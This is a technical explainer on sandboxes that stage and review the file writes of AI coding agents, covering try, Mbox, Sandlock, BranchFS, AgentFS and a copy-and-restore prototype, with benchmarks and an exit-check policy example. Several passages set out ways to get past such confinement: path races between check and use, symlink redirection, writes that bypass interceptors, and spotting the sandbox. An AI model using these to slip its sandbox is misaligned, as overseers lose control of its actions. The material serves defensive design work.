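Some entries under `/` are not stored on any disk. `/proc` is a pseudo-filesystem, a set of paths through which the kernel reports on running processes and accepts some settings. `/dev` contains device files, such as `/dev/null`, which discards whatever a program writes to it. An overlay can stage an edit to an ordinary file, but copying a device or a kernel setting into its upper directory would make no sense.

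`try` builds these parts separately. It mounts a new `/proc` for the private process namespace and makes selected device files, including `null`, `zero` and `random`, available in the new `/dev`. It also links the names for standard input, output and error to the real streams, so the command's output goes directly to Ana's terminal or to the agent without being held for the exit check.

Finally, `try` enters a second new namespace to separate the command's processes from its own. It changes the root directory to `tmproot` and starts the command. `/home/ana/site/index.html` now refers to the file in the overlay, so full paths are as safe as relative ones. Each subprocess inherits the root and the namespaces from the process that started it. If a Python tool starts a shell that runs `make`, and `make` starts a compiler, the compiler's files still end up in the same upper directories.

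Lamprou and colleagues call this environment a semisolate because it only partly isolates the command. A container normally gives a program a fresh set of files, but under `try` the program finds Ana's installed compilers, configuration and project in their usual places, and the developer doesn't have to prepare anything.

The option `-t` adds a log of reads and writes in the order they happened, which the upper directory doesn't provide. It uses `strace`, a program that records another program's system calls. Recording every read and write would be slow, so `try` mainly traces calls that take a path, such as `open`, `mkdir` and `unlink`. A filter in the kernel picks these out and lets the rest run without interruption. When `grep` searches two files, for example, the log shows that it opened `one.txt` before `two.txt`. The log also includes failed attempts to open files that don't exist,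 which matter because a program may look for an optional configuration file and behave differently if someone later creates it.

### Hiding files with whiteouts

By default, a command under `try` can read everything that Ana can, so staging its writes does not protect her secrets. Lamprou, Zhu and colleagues give the example of the JavaScript package `eslint-scope` in *Controlling Opaque-Component Effects with Semisolates and Ef*, a review draft of the paper on `try` under another name. The installation script in version 3.7.2 of the package read login tokens from `.npmrc`, a configuration file in the user's home directory, and sent them over the network.

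The option `-i` takes a pattern and hides all paths that match it. `try` creates an extra directory, fills it with whiteouts for those paths, and places it in the overlay between the upper directory and the real files. If Ana hides `.npmrc`, the kernel searches for it in this order:

1. the upper directory, which has no such file at the start;
2. the extra directory, where the kernel finds a whiteout and stops;
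3. Ana's real home directory, which it never reaches.

The installation script gets the usual error for a missing file. If it creates its own `.npmrc`, the new file goes into the upper directory and stays visible from then on. Lamprou and colleagues point out that running `rm` on the files in one staged command and stacking the next command on top gives the same result, but the extra layer makes that first command unnecessary.

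They used `-i` for the tests with the injected attack on `/etc/passwd`, the list of user accounts. The attack was in a pre-commit hook, a script that Git runs before it records a change. With `/etc/passwd` hidden, all five repositories still recorded the intended changes correctly. But someone had to know in advance which file the attack would read. Ana would have to list her keys, tokens and browser data herself, and anything she forgot would stay readable.

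### How much time `try` adds

Lamprou and colleagues timed 25 workloads on one machine with an 8-core 3.7 GHz Intel Xeon processor, 64 GB of memory and Linux 6.1. They compared running each workload directly on the machine, under `try`, and in a Docker container. The Docker time includes creating the container, copying the input files in, running the command, removing the container and copying the results out. It does not include building the image, which is the prepared set of files the container starts from.

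| Five workloads of each kind | Time under `try`, relative to a direct run | `try` compared with Docker |
|---|---|---|
| Scripts written by ChatGPT | 1.1–1.9× | 1.3–225.7× faster |
| Shell programs, with tracing | 1.0–1.7× | 1.1–18.7× faster |
| Repositories with an injected attack | 1.0–1.3× | 1.4–4.2× faster |
| Common Unix commands, with tracing | 1.7–8.3× | 1.6–2.2× faster |
| Commands with a dry-run mode | 4.9–82.6× (relative to the dry run) | 1.2–3.2× faster |

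Overhead ranges from 1.0 to 8.3 times the direct running time, excluding the last row, where the comparison is with each command's own dry run.

The 225.7-times speedup over Docker comes from a script that searches 100 directories of 10,000 files each for names ending in `.txt`. Because the script only reads directories and prints names, `try` adds little time beyond its set-up, and the script took 1.3 times as long as in a direct run. Docker had to set up and remove a container holding the input, and copying a million files presumably took most of that time. The second-largest speedup, 58.2 times, was for a search for error messages in a log of 10 million lines, which Docker also had to copy.

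So the large ratios come mostly from copying. Docker can avoid the copy by mounting a real directory into the container, but then the command writes directly to the real files. The comparison is fair for someone who wants to review changes before applying them, but it doesn't show that `try` would be 200 times faster than Docker in ordinary use.

For short commands, the fixed cost of setting up and removing the environment matters most. An almost empty program that creates no files took 165 milliseconds under `try`. Of this, 42 went into mounting the overlays, 37 into creating directories, 19 into providing device files and 26 into removing them again. The other 41 milliseconds covered the remaining steps, such as entering the namespace and running the program itself. If T is the command's normal running time in seconds, a rough estimate without tracing or many file changes is

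time under `try` ÷ T ≈ 1 + 0.165 / T.

A command that normally takes 20 milliseconds would take about nine times as long, while a 10-second build would take less than 2% longer. This explains why `cp` has the worst overhead in the table, at 8.3 times, although tracing also adds to it. If an agent ran 200 short commands, the session would take about 33 seconds longer. That is probably tolerable if the model needs several seconds to choose each command.

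Large numbers of changed files are a more serious problem. One test program created five files of 1 GB each and took 9.2 seconds under `try`. Another created 10,000 files of 16 bytes each, only 160 KB in all, and took 11 seconds, including 6.3 seconds to leave the namespace. Lamprou and colleagues attribute the delay to going through the files in the upper directory, but in their review draft they attributed it to the kernel unmounting overlays, so the explanation is less certain than the measurement.

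This matters because agents often install packages, which can consist of thousands of small files. In a test that appears in the review draft but not in the published paper, Lamprou and colleagues installed four JavaScript packages, each of which put between 7,391 and 8,565 files into the upper directory. No installation took more than 1.3 times as long as a direct run. If leaving the namespace took as long per file as in the test with 10,000 files, it would add around 5 seconds. That is consistent with a 1.3-fold increase only if the installation normally takes 17 seconds or more, which is plausible for a large installation. A faster installation from files already on the disk might slow down by a larger factor.

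### Programs that behave differently under `try`

Every workload gave the same results with `try` as in a direct run. Lamprou and colleagues checked this by comparing checksums, short values computed from file contents, for the entire filesystem after each run. The code and the scripts for repeating the evaluation are public and received an award at OSDI, the systems conference where the work was presented in July 2026. But most of the workloads search, sort, compress and copy files, which are tasks well suited to an overlay. The limits listed in the paper concern other kinds of program.

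A process in the namespace appears to be root, but it cannot switch to another user or work on files that another user owns, because the namespace maps only one user. The PostgreSQL server, for example, refuses to start as root. Under `try`, it would appear to be running as root and would have no ordinary account to switch to. An agent could not test a web application that uses such a database inside the overlay without extra setup.

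Appearing to be root also lets a command write to files whose permissions forbid writing. If Ana has marked a configuration file as read-only, a script that would normally fail to edit it succeeds under `try`, so the staged result differs from what a direct run would have produced. Some programs also check whether they are running as root and change their behavior, and Lamprou and colleagues say this may affect `npm`.

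An account can also belong to several groups, which give it access to shared files, but the namespace covers only one of them. A command that enters a directory belonging to another of Ana's groups can stop with an error. The add-on `try-gidmapper` handles this case. The developers keep it separate because it lets the namespace do more, which has security consequences they don't try to address in `try` itself.

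Processes use signals to tell each other to stop or reload their settings, but signals cannot leave the process namespace. If an agent edits a web server's configuration and then signals the running server to reload it, the signal does not reach the server. The user cannot turn this isolation off, because `try` needs the namespaces to mount its overlays without administrator rights. The kernel also ends every process in the namespace when its first process exits, including programs the agent started in the background. A test server started by one `try` command will therefore be gone when the next one runs, unless the operator puts both steps into the same run.

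The remaining problems involve pseudo-filesystems and physical devices. A program that changes a kernel setting through `/proc`, or needs a graphics card or USB device, may not have what it requires in the environment that `try` builds.

These differences also make the sandbox easy to detect, since a program can check whether it appears to be root or whether very few other processes are running. Deliberate evasion is outside the scope of `try`, and *Do, or do not. There is no try* warns that `try` is a prototype and that users should not run commands they don't trust in it. Network access stays open unless the user turns it off with `-x`.

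## How can writes be captured or undone without mounting an overlay?

`try` relies on user namespaces, which some administrators disable, and on OverlayFS, which exists only on Linux. A sandbox can avoid these requirements by intercepting the system call that opens a file, or by running a program that acts as the filesystem. It can also let the command write to the real files and restore them from a copy afterwards.

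### Mbox rewrites file paths

*Practical and Effective Sandboxing for Non-root Users* (Kim and Zeldovich, 2013) presents Mbox, a tool that lets ordinary Linux users stage a program's writes without a mount or a namespace. Mbox extends `strace`, which `try` uses to log system calls.

A program opens a file by passing its path to the kernel. Mbox pauses the program at this point and, if necessary, replaces the path with one in a private staging directory. It follows these rules:

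- If the staging directory already has a copy of the file, Mbox substitutes the path of that copy.
- If the program deleted the file earlier, Mbox substitutes a path in the staging directory where no file exists.
- If the call could change a file that has no copy yet, Mbox makes one and substitutes its path.

In all other cases the path stays the same and the program reads the real file. An edit to `index.html` therefore changes a staged copy and leaves the real page as it was, as copy-up does in OverlayFS.

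When the program ends, Mbox lists the changes and prompts the user to choose what to do with them. The staging directory is an ordinary directory, so Ana can inspect it with her usual tools or reuse it for the next command. When Mbox copies a file, it also records a checksum of the original. If the real file no longer matches that checksum at commit, it has changed since the copy was made, and Mbox prompts the user to merge the two versions.

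Mbox avoids pausing the program at every system call by using seccomp, a kernel filter like the one used for `try`'s log. The filter lets `read` and `write` through because they work only on files the program has already opened, and Mbox has already chosen those files. When Kim and Zeldovich unpacked the Linux source code, Mbox had to handle only 90,000 of the 543,000 system calls. Unpacking took 20.9% longer than normal with the filter and 40.3% longer without it.

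Mbox slowed parallel work more because the processes had to wait for it. Compiling the Linux kernel took 13.9% longer with one job at a time and 45.2% longer with four. A purely numerical benchmark, which makes few system calls, took only 0.1% longer.

### Changing a path after the check

When a sandbox intercepts system calls, the kernel may act on something different from what the sandbox checked. Garfinkel (2003), in *Traps and Pitfalls*, describes several ways this happened in Janus, an earlier sandbox that allowed or refused system calls.

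The path of a file is text in the program's memory, and the program gives the kernel only the address of that text. If two threads share the memory, one can change the text while the other waits:

1. Thread A calls `open` with the address of the text `/tmp/foo`, a file that the policy allows.
2. The sandbox pauses A, reads the text and approves the call.
3. Thread B overwrites the text with `/etc/shadow`, the file that holds the system's password data.
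4. The kernel resumes A's call, reads the text again and opens `/etc/shadow`.

In a staging sandbox, B could restore the original path just after the sandbox replaced it, so A's write would reach the real file.

Mbox prevents this by putting the new path in a read-only section of the program's memory. If the program tries to make that section writable, Mbox kills it. Garfinkel used the same technique in early versions of Janus but abandoned it over concerns about speed and about guarding the read-only section. Janus later copied paths into the kernel's memory, which required a special kernel module.

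Protecting a path's text does not help if the filesystem changes. A symbolic link is a file that points to another path, and a second process can redirect the link between the check and the open. Moving a directory can have the same effect. In one of Garfinkel's examples, a process in `/tmp/foo/bar` tries to open `../../etc/shadow`, where each `..` means one directory up. The sandbox resolves this to `/tmp/etc/shadow` and approves it. A second process then moves `/tmp/foo/bar` to `/tmp/bar`, so the same text now leads to `/etc/shadow`.

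An interceptor can also miss writes that don't go through the calls it watches. A crashing program may leave a core dump, a file with the contents of its memory, without calling `open`. A program outside the sandbox can also use a local socket to pass in a file that is already open for writing, which lets the sandboxed program change the real file without giving a path.

### How Sandlock redirects file operations

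Sandlock uses a newer kernel feature, seccomp user notification. When a confined process makes one of the selected system calls, the kernel pauses the process and notifies a supervisor outside the sandbox. The supervisor can return a result or an error, or let the kernel run the call.

Docs.rs' *sandlock-cli 0.8.3*, the manual for Sandlock's command-line tool, explains that write capture applies to a working directory that the operator chooses. The supervisor keeps the changes in an upper directory and handles these calls:

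- `openat` opens a file. If the process wants to write, the supervisor directs it to a copy in the upper directory. If the process only wants to read, it gets the staged copy if there is one and the real file otherwise.
- `unlinkat`, `renameat2` and `mkdirat` delete a file, rename one and create a directory. The supervisor stages the change.
- `getdents64` lists a directory. The supervisor merges the real entries with the staged ones.

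This gives the command much the same view of the project as OverlayFS would. But Sandlock needs no user namespace, so the command does not appear to run as root. This should avoid the problem `try` has with PostgreSQL. Sandlock normally requires Linux 6.12 or later, but Multikernel's *sandlock Go SDK* (2026) lets an operator run it on older kernels by giving up some of Landlock's protections.

Linux man-pages' *seccomp_unotify(2)*, the manual page for seccomp's notification feature, warns against using the feature to enforce a security policy. If the supervisor approves a system call and tells the kernel to continue, the kernel reads the arguments from the program's memory again, and an attacker may have changed them since the supervisor checked them.

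The supervisor can avoid the second reading by carrying out the operation itself. When a process asks to open a file, the supervisor reads the path once, opens the file it has chosen and passes the open file to the waiting process. The kernel never carries out the original call, so changing the path afterwards has no effect.

Wang and Zheng describe this method for Sandlock's network calls. The supervisor copies the destination address, checks the copy and uses it to connect. It also confirms that the requesting process still exists, because a new process could have reused its process ID. They give less detail about file calls. Redirecting an open to the upper directory requires a different path from the one the process supplied, so the supervisor presumably also opens staged files itself.

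Sandlock cannot take over a call that starts a new program, because the program has to start in the process that made the call. If the operator's policy needs to inspect the program's arguments, Sandlock first freezes every thread and process that might share the memory holding them, then reads the arguments and lets the call continue. If it cannot freeze all of those threads and processes, it refuses the call.

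Sandlock doesn't pass file paths to the operator's runtime rules. It leaves path permissions to Landlock, which checks the file the kernel is actually opening. Landlock can also block a write that bypasses the supervisor, but only if the policy doesn't allow direct writes to that location. In the manual's dry-run example, the operator gives the command write access to the working directory, so Landlock wouldn't block such a write there.

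### What Sandlock's tests measured

Wang and Zheng tested Sandlock on a machine with a six-core AMD Ryzen 5 processor and 8 GB of memory. Running `echo`, which only prints its arguments, took about 5 milliseconds longer in Sandlock than without a sandbox. Docker took about 44 times as long as Sandlock.

They also ran Redis, a database that keeps its data in memory:

| Redis 7, requests per second | Direct run | Sandlock |
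|---|---|---|
| Storing a value | 75,500 | 75,200 |
| Retrieving a value | 73,900 | 74,200 |

The differences are within the normal variation between runs. Docker reached about 76% of the direct speed.

Both tests used Sandlock's default static rules, without write capture, so the 5 milliseconds can't be compared with the 165 milliseconds `try` takes to set up and remove its overlays. Redis would also be a poor test of write capture because it answers most requests from memory, over connections that are already open. A compiler or package installer would be a much better test because it opens thousands of files.

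The closest measurement in the paper is for network messages that pass through the supervisor. Sending a short request and receiving the reply took 55 microseconds, compared with 20 in a direct run. Both ends of the connection were in a sandbox, so each of the two messages added roughly 17 microseconds. If each intercepted file call added the same delay, 10,000 of them would add about 0.2 seconds, not counting the time to copy files. Mbox's results for compiling the Linux kernel are better evidence of the overhead of write capture, although Mbox uses an older way of intercepting calls.

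Ten further tests checked whether Sandlock enforces its policies:

- Four tried to read and write files inside and outside the permitted paths.
- Two tried to connect to a permitted and a forbidden network address.
- Two tried to read a private directory from a stage of a pipeline that had access and from one that did not.
- Two tried to exceed the limits on processes and memory.

Sandlock gave the correct result in all ten tests, but none of them committed or discarded a staged write. The paper therefore provides no evidence that Sandlock captures every change, or that discarding leaves the project exactly as it was. Wang and Zheng also ran unmodified Python, `make`, Node and `pytest` under Sandlock, but left a systematic compatibility study to future work.

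### BranchFS and parallel attempts

Sandlock can also leave write capture to BranchFS, a separate filesystem by the same developers. BranchFS uses FUSE, a kernel feature that lets an ordinary program act as a filesystem. When a process opens or changes a file in BranchFS, the kernel passes the request to the BranchFS program. By then the kernel has read the path from the process's memory, so a second thread can no longer change it.

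*Fork, Explore, Commit* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) presents BranchFS, which is designed for agents that try several solutions at once. If an agent has three ideas for fixing a bug in Ana's project, BranchFS can create a branch for each, with its own staging directory. The agent can then edit files and run tests in all three branches in parallel, without changes in one appearing in the others.

BranchFS uses copy-on-write, so branches share the original files until a file is about to be changed. As in OverlayFS, the branch then gets a copy of the whole file, and markers (called tombstones in BranchFS) hide deleted files. Branches can be nested, and BranchFS searches the current branch first, then its parents and finally the real files.

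When the first branch commits, BranchFS applies that branch's deletions to the parent, copies in its changed files and increases the parent's version number. The other two branches become invalid because they started from the old version. This avoids merging conflicting edits, but the agent can't combine a bug fix from one branch with a new test from another. Wang and Zheng leave merging to future work.

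Programs may still be running in the invalid branches. If one of them has mapped a file from its branch into memory, the kernel sends it a signal that normally crashes it. Wang and Zheng propose a new system call, `branch()`, that would create the branches together with their processes and reliably stop the losing ones. They had not implemented it when they published the paper. For now, a Python library starts and manages each branch's processes.

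Their measurements cover the filesystem alone, on the same model of processor as the Sandlock tests. Creating a branch took about 0.3 milliseconds, whether the project had 100 files or 10,000. The time for a commit depended on how much had changed:

| Size of the change | Commit | Discard |
|---|---|---|
| 1 KB | 0.32 ms | 0.32 ms |
| 100 KB | 0.51 ms | 0.37 ms |
| 1 MB | 2.1 ms | 0.89 ms |

BranchFS read a 50 MB file at 19% of normal speed, or at 82% with an option that lets the kernel read unchanged files directly. Writing was slightly faster than normal, but only because BranchFS ignores a program's requests to force data onto the disk until the branch commits.

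None of these tests creates or changes thousands of small files, as installing packages does. Such a workload could be much slower than the results for one large file suggest, because every file operation may require a round trip to the BranchFS program.

BranchFS also has gaps in what it captures. If the project contains a symbolic link with an absolute path outside the branch, a write through that link would change the real file immediately, unless another sandbox such as Landlock prevented it. When BranchFS copies a file that has several hard links, the copy is no longer linked to the file's other names. BranchFS also cannot store sockets, device files or named pipes in a branch.

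Wang and Zheng list freedom from root rights as an advantage over OverlayFS, although `try` also mounts OverlayFS without them.

### AgentFS keeps the changes in a database

AgentFS, from the database company Turso, stages the changes from a whole agent session instead of one command. Turso's *AgentFS with copy-on-write overlay filesystem* describes how `agentfs run claude` starts the coding agent Claude Code in a project directory. AgentFS keeps all changes to that directory in an SQLite database and leaves the real files unchanged. When the agent changes a file, AgentFS first copies the whole file into the database. A table in the same database lists deleted files.

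In Turso's example, the agent deletes `README.md`. Git reports no changes on the real filesystem, but it reports the deletion when the user opens a second terminal and joins the session by its identifier. The user can choose this identifier, for example to match a feature's Git branch. A developer can therefore inspect the agent's work with ordinary tools while the agent is still running. Later commands also build on earlier changes without a commit in between.

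On Linux, AgentFS uses FUSE, along with user and mount namespaces that make most other paths read-only. Like `try`, it therefore needs a system that allows user namespaces. On macOS, FUSE would require an extra kernel extension, so AgentFS runs a small local NFS server and mounts the project from it. The built-in `sandbox-exec` tool blocks writes elsewhere.

Some locations stay directly writable, including, in the example, `.claude`, `.local` and `.npm` in the user's home directory and, on Linux, `/tmp`. They hold settings and caches that the agent needs, but many tools also install programs for a single user in `.local`. An agent could replace one of those programs, and deleting the session would not restore the original. The agent can also read every file the user can.

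Turso's post describes version 0.4 and includes no benchmark or independent test. It also doesn't describe a command for applying a session's changes to the real project. A user could presumably commit the work to Git from inside the session and push it to a server, but this would leave out files that Git ignores.

### Copying the project first and restoring it later

The last approach doesn't capture writes at all. The sandbox copies the project, runs the command on the real files and restores the copy if the command fails. Yan (2025), in *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents*, built a prototype in Python that first sorts each command into one of three groups:

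- Commands on a list of safe ones, such as `ls` and `git status`, run without a copy.
- Commands on a list of destructive ones, such as `rm -rf /`, do not run.
- All other commands, such as `pip install`, run after the prototype has copied the project.

The prototype decides whether to restore the copy from the command's exit code, which is 0 for success. If S is the project before the command and Δ is the set of changes that the command made, the result is

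- S + Δ if the exit code is 0
- S otherwise.

This is simple, and the command runs in its normal environment, without the differences that `try` introduces. But an exit code shows only whether the program reported an error. `rm -r src` returns 0 after deleting all of Ana's source code, so the prototype would discard its copy and keep the deletion. The prototype can also undo a correct edit. An agent might change a port number and run the tests in one command, `sed -i s/8000/9000/ config.json && pytest`. If a test fails only because it needs updating, `pytest` still returns an error and the prototype undoes the edit.

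By default, Sandlock also uses the exit code to commit staged changes after a success or discard them after an error. It can instead keep the changes for review before any of them reach the real project.

Restoring a copy has other risks. Any program that uses the project while the command is running gets the half-finished changes. If Ana saves a file during that time, restoring the copy may overwrite her work. The copy also covers only the project, so restoring it would not recover Ana's photographs if a command deleted them. The script from the first section, `sh delete.sh`, can delete files all over the machine, and a filter that looks for destructive commands would probably not recognize it. Its `rm` would delete the copy too if the copy were stored anywhere that Ana can write.

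Yan tested the prototype on a project of about 250 MB with ten scenarios, five valid and five with syntax errors, destructive commands or conflicting dependencies. Across four categories of 20 attempts each, the prototype allowed all the safe commands, blocked all the destructive ones on its list, restored the project after every failure and kept every valid change. Yan reports this as 100% interception and 100% rollback.

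These results show that the basic mechanism works, but they are weak evidence of safety. Blocking listed commands is little indication of how well the mechanism handles unlisted ones. The 80 attempts came from only ten scenarios, so many must have been near-repeats. Even if all 20 attempts in a category had been independent, a perfect score would be consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 14%, at 95% confidence. The test also did not cover harmful commands that exit successfully, which is where the design is weakest.

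The reported speed contains an error. Yan gives the overhead as 14.5%, or about 1.8 seconds, for a `pip install` that took 4.69 seconds directly and 6.51 seconds with the prototype. Those times give

(6.51 − 4.69) ÷ 4.69 ≈ 39%.

Most of the extra time went into copying the project, so the delay depends on the size of the project, not on how much the command changes. A 1 GB project would add about 7 seconds to every command that needs a copy. Some filesystems, including ZFS, can take a snapshot without copying the files, and Yan suggests using these snapshots in a later version.

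### Requirements and costs

The figures below come from different machines and workloads, so they don't show which system is fastest.

| Approach | Privileges | Platform | What can change real files before a commit | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System calls: Mbox | Ordinary user | Linux | Writes that bypass the intercepted calls | 0.1–45.2% more time |
| System calls: Sandlock | Ordinary user | Linux 6.12 or later by default | Permitted writes outside the working directory, and any that bypass the supervisor | About 5 ms at start-up with write capture off; no published figure with it on |
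| Branching filesystem: BranchFS | Ordinary user, with FUSE | Linux | Writes through absolute links that lead out of the branch | 0.3 ms to create a branch; 0.3–2.1 ms to commit up to 1 MB; reads at 19% or 82% of normal speed |
| Session database: AgentFS | Ordinary user; needs user namespaces on Linux | Linux and macOS | Writes to permitted locations such as `.local` and `.npm` | No figure in Turso's post |
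| Copy and restore: Yan's prototype | Ordinary user | Tested on Linux | Every write | 1.8 s per copied command for a 250 MB project |

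## How are the captured writes checked and applied when the command exits?

When a command's last process has ended, its changes are in the upper directory and the real files are unchanged. The exit check lists these changes and uses the policy to reach a verdict on each. It must wait for the last process to end because a process still running in the background could alter a staged file after the check had approved it.

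### From staged files to verdicts

The function below checks an OverlayFS upper directory, `upper`, against the real directory under it, `real`. The policy, `rules`, is an ordered list.

```python
def exit_check(upper, real, rules):
    for entry in walk(upper):               # a directory before its contents
        path = real / entry.relative_to(upper)
        if is_whiteout(entry):
            changes = [("deleted", path)]
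        elif not os.path.lexists(path):
            changes = [("created", path)]
        elif contents(entry) != contents(path):
            changes = [("changed", path)]
        elif metadata(entry) != metadata(path):
            changes = [("metadata", path)]
        else:
            changes = []                    # copied up but never altered
        if hides_real_files(entry):
            changes += [("deleted", p) for p in below(path) if not staged(p)]
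        for kind, p in changes:
            yield kind, p, first_match(rules, kind, p)
```

For a file, `contents` returns the type and the bytes. For a symbolic link, it returns the path stored in the link. For a directory, it returns only the type, because the files inside have their own entries. `metadata` returns the owner, the permissions and any extended attributes that OverlayFS didn't add.

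A whiteout, an opaque directory, or a file that has replaced a directory can hide many real files at once. `hides_real_files` tests for these cases, and the check lists every hidden file as a deletion so that deletion rules apply to each one.

`first_match` tries the rules in order and returns the action of the first one whose kind and path both fit. If no rule fits, it returns "deny".

### An invented `npm install`

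Suppose an agent runs `npm install` in Ana's project to add a charting package. This run and its numbers are invented. One of the downloaded packages is malicious, and its installation script changes two files that have nothing to do with charts. Ana's policy has five lines, in which `**` stands for everything below a directory:

```
1  deny   any kind           /home/ana/site/.git/**
2  allow  any kind           /home/ana/site/node_modules/**
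3  allow  created, changed   /home/ana/site/**
4  allow  created, changed   /home/ana/.npm/_cacache/**
5  deny   any kind           /**
```

The check returns 7,904 verdicts:

| Path under `/home/ana` | Kind | First matching line | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7,900 files in `site/node_modules` | created | 2 | allow |
| `site/package-lock.json` | changed | 3 | allow |
| one file in `.npm/_cacache` | created | 4 | allow |
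| `.npmrc` | changed | 5 | deny |
| `site/.git/hooks/post-checkout` | created | 1 | deny |

The lock file records the exact version of every installed package, so an installation is supposed to change it. The new file in `_cacache` is a download that npm keeps for reuse. `.npmrc` holds Ana's login token, and the script has added a line that makes npm fetch future packages from the attacker's server. The hook is a script that Git runs whenever Ana switches branches. It would run outside the sandbox with all of Ana's permissions, perhaps days after she approved the installation.

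The order of the lines matters because lines 1 and 3 both match the hook. If line 3 came first, the check would allow the hook. Line 1 can also be too strict. During installation, Husky, a popular JavaScript tool, sets up Git hooks that developers want, so Ana would have to add an exception for it.

Line 2 is the weakest part of this policy because it approves 7,900 files by their location alone. If the malicious package had put its code in `node_modules`, Ana would run it the next time she started her application. A sandbox that accepts or rejects all of a run's writes together would reject every write here because of the two denied entries.

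### Misleading entries and missing ones

Symbolic links can make a harmless path dangerous. Writing through an existing link is safe under `try`, because the staged file appears at its true destination. If `site/logs` points to `/var/log/site`, a write to `site/logs/today.txt` ends up under `var/log/site` in the upper directory, and the policy is applied to that path. But the command may also create a link, such as one from `site/assets` to `/home/ana/.ssh`. The check finds a new entry inside the project, and line 3 allows it. A later tool that copies images into `site/assets` would then write to the directory with Ana's SSH keys. A policy should cover a new link's target as well as its location.

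Permission changes are easy to miss because the file's contents stay the same. `chmod 644` on a private key lets every user of the machine read it, and a check that compared only contents would drop the entry as an unaltered copy. Treating metadata changes as a separate kind ensures that they reach the policy. Ana's line 3 leaves this kind out, so if an agent made `site/deploy.sh` executable, line 5 would deny the change.

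The largest gap is that the check compares only the files' state before the command with their state after it. Suppose a command creates a Git hook, runs `git commit`, which triggers the hook, and then deletes the hook. The upper directory contains the new commit and no trace of the hook. The log from `try -t` would include the hook's path but not its contents. If the command edits an existing file and then restores it, the staged copy is identical to the original, as it would be if a program had opened the file and written nothing. The copy's modification time may reveal the edit, but a program can reset it.

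Designers accept this gap partly because the net result is much faster to apply. For *One-way Isolation* (2005), Sun, Liang and colleagues built a staging filesystem for Linux that lets a program read the real system's files but keeps its writes inside. They compared committing by replaying a log of every change the program had made with committing only the final state. On a benchmark that created 1,515 files and then deleted them all, replaying took 225 seconds and applying the final state took 0.07 seconds. For a software build with many temporary files, the times were 16.9 and 0.35 seconds.

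The final state has to include the names that the command removed. If a program renames `a` to `b` and edits it, copying only `b` into the real directory leaves the old `a` behind. OverlayFS marks `a` as removed with a whiteout. Sun and colleagues kept a short log of files created and deleted and of names added and removed, and dropped pairs of entries that cancelled out. In both designs, a check on the final state alone can't distinguish a file that the program deleted from one that it renamed and then deleted.

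### How `try` applies the changes

If Ana accepts the list, `try` goes through the upper directory from the top. Lamprou and colleagues describe what it does with each kind of entry:

- A staged file replaces the real file at its path.
- A whiteout makes `try` delete the real file or directory.
- An opaque directory replaces whatever is at its path, and so does a directory where there used to be a file.

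They write that any other directory also replaces the original. Presumably `try` updates the original, because actually replacing it would delete every file the command hadn't changed, and their checksum comparisons found no such losses. If Ana stacked the run on an earlier uncommitted one, `try` applies the earlier run's changes first.

`try` handles each directory before its contents. Suppose `site/build` is a link to a shared disk, and the command replaces it with an ordinary directory containing `app.js`. If the commit moved `app.js` first, the file would end up on the shared disk, because `site/build` would still be the old link.

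If the upper directory and the destination are on the same filesystem, `try` uses the `rename` system call, which points the filename to the new file without copying any data. Another program that opens the file gets either the complete old version or the complete new one. If the two are on different filesystems, `try` uses the `mv` command, which has to copy the data, so an interruption can leave an incomplete file at the destination.

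Even with `rename`, only each individual replacement is atomic, meaning it happens completely or not at all. The whole commit is a long series of replacements, and Lamprou and colleagues describe no journal or recovery step. If Ana's laptop lost power partway through the hypothetical installation, she could end up with 4,000 of the 7,900 new files and the old lock file. If the upper directory is on disk, the remaining files would still be there, and a second commit might apply them. Inside a Docker container, where `try` often stages files in memory, the remaining files would be lost.

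Restarting an interrupted commit can also delete files. A commit program might replace an opaque directory with an empty one and then move the files in one at a time. If it stopped halfway and restarted, it would find the opaque mark again and empty the directory, including the files it had already moved. A journal prevents this. The program first records what it is about to do and keeps the old versions, so after a crash it can either finish the commit or undo it.

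Other programs can also use the project during the commit, so a test runner might load the new version of one file and the old version of another. Sun and colleagues locked all affected files until the commit was complete, using mandatory locks, which the kernel enforces on every program. Linux dropped mandatory locks in version 5.15, so a current sandbox can't use this method. The locks also didn't protect against a crash, because they disappear when the machine stops. Wang and Zheng don't specify any locking or recovery for Sandlock's commits.

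### When someone edits the real files during the run

Suppose npm copies up `package.json` and adds the charting package to it. While the command is still running, Ana adds a line to the real `package.json`. The commit then replaces her version with the staged one, which doesn't have her line. Lamprou and colleagues describe no check for this in `try`.

Ana can lose work even if the command changed nothing. If a program opened `notes.txt` for writing but didn't change it, the upper directory has an identical copy. Once she edits the real file, the two differ, so the exit check reports the old copy as a change and the commit would overwrite her edit with it. A checksum comparison like Mbox's would prevent both losses.

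Checksums of copied files don't catch a stale read. Suppose two agents work on the project in separate overlays. Agent A renames a function in `lib.js`. Agent B has already read the old `lib.js` and adds a call to `app.js` that uses the function's old name. No file appears in both upper directories, so both commits go through and the application breaks.

Research on isolated execution took up this question long before AI agents. Liang, Venkatakrishnan and Sekar (2003) gave the user a summary of modified files when an untrusted program ended, and the user could then commit or discard them. In their later work, Sun and colleagues admitted that the earlier tool had no systematic solution for commits, and they looked for a rule that would say when an automatic commit is safe. Let I be everything the command did inside the sandbox, H everything that other programs did to the real files in the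 meantime, and R and W the sets of files that each read and wrote. They considered three rules:

- **Noninterference.** Neither side may write a file that the other read or wrote, so R(I) ∩ W(H), W(I) ∩ R(H) and W(I) ∩ W(H) must all be empty. This is easy to understand but too strict. If Ana saved a file and the command read it only afterwards, the command used the current version, yet the rule forbids the commit.
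- **Serializability.** The result must be the same as if I and H had run one after the other, in either order. Databases use this rule, but it can surprise the user of a sandbox. If the command edits a file that someone else deletes in the meantime, "I, then H" is a valid order. The user would approve the edited file and then find that it no longer exists.
- **Atomic execution at commit time.** The result must be the same as if H had finished first and the whole command had then run in an instant.

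Sun and colleagues chose atomic execution. They could test it with little information, because it requires only that for every file f that the command read,

time of the command's first read of f > time of the last change to the real f.

If this holds, reading f again at commit time would give the same data. Writes don't need their own check, because a write has the same result whenever it happens. A command that keeps part of a file's old contents, for example by appending a line, counts as having read the file.

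In the example with two agents, B read `lib.js` at 10:05 and A committed its new version at 10:10, so the test finds a conflict when B tries to commit. This result depends on which file time the test checks. Linux keeps two relevant times for a file, one for the last change to its contents and one for the last change to its record in the filesystem. If A wrote its staged `lib.js` at 10:00 and committed it by `rename`, the contents time stays at 10:00, before B's read, and only the record time changes to 10:10. Sun and colleagues used both times, so their test would catch this conflict, but a test that used only the contents time would miss it.

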